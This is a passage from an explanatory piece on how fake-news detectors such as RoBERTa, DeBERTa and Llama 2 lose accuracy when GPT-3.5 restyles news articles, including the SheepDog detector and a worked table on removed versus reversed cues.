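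| DeBERTa | 86.3 → 74.6 | 73.8 → 71.0 | 83.7 → 53.3 |
| Llama 2 13B, without training on the task | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The decrease of up to 38% reported in the abstract is for Llama 2 on LUN. Llama 2 answered a question about each article without training on any of the datasets, so it can't have learned a shortcut from them. Its score of 32.6 also doesn't show that it was following the style, because a detector that gave every article the same label would score 33.3. Among the fine-tuned language models, the largest drop was about 32 points.

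Wu and colleagues attribute the large drops on LUN to its fake articles, which are satire, hoaxes and propaganda with distinctive styles. The choice of tabloid also mattered. When they replaced the *National Enquirer* with *The Sun*, a British tabloid, RoBERTa's score on restyled LUN articles rose from 52.5 to 68.3. Replacing CNN with *The New York Times* changed the score by only about a point. The fake articles were the same in both tabloid tests, so the 16-point difference comes from the real articles. GPT-3.5 may have made these more sensational when imitating the *National Enquirer* than when imitating *The Sun*, or changed more of the facts.

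Wu and colleagues checked the facts only in a different set of rewrites, which they made in an objective tone for training. GPT-3.5 judged that the central claim of one version followed from the other in 86% to 89% of cases. Even these rewrites can change the facts. One fake story mentions photos of Malia Obama smoking marijuana, and in the rewrite she is "allegedly" smoking it. Tabloid rewrites probably change the facts more. The experiment also lacks a control in which GPT-3.5 rewrites the articles but keeps real ones sober and fake ones sensational. Such a control would show how much of the drop comes from GPT-3.5 itself.

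Their own detector, SheepDog, provides indirect evidence that most of the restyled articles still contained enough information to separate real from fake. They trained RoBERTa on each article together with a sober and a sensational rewrite, and penalised it when its predictions for the three versions differed. SheepDog scored 85.6 on the restyled LUN articles, compared with 53.3 without the training rewrites. Training on GPT-3.5's writing may also have contributed to this gain. On PolitiFact, SheepDog fell from 88.4 to 81.0 when the articles were restyled, so damage from rewriting could account for much of the 11 points that RoBERTa lost there.

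### Why the drops are smaller than with a planted cue

No fine-tuned detector in these news experiments fell far below chance, whereas BERT's accuracy dropped to 7% when Wan and colleagues planted simple or complex word choice as a cue in the training data and reversed it in the test data. One reason is that natural cues are less reliable, so a classifier gains less from relying on them during training. In MultiNLI, for instance, 53% of the examples with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with a third of all examples.

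Edits like those of Ravuru and Srivastava also remove a cue without replacing it with the opposite one. Suppose the rest of a text gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the correct label, and the cue is independent evidence. A cue that was right 90% of the time in training has odds of 9 to 1, so it multiplies the text's odds by 9 when it points to the correct label and divides them by 9 when it points to the wrong one. Without the cue, the odds stay at 3 to 1. The table gives the resulting probability of the correct label.

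| How often the cue was right in training | Cue as in training | Cue removed | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 75% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 75% | 25% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 75% | 3% |

Removing the weakest cue lowers performance by 7 points, while reversing the strongest lowers it by almost 97. The restyled news articles are meant to reverse a cue, but GPT-3.5's imitation of the *National Enquirer* may only partly resemble the fake news in the training data. The link between style and truth also varies between datasets. It is probably weak in GossipCop, since real and fake stories about celebrities can sound much alike. RoBERTa lost only 3 points there, perhaps because style did little to predict the label in its training articles. The same model could still fail badly after training on articles in which style predicted the label better.
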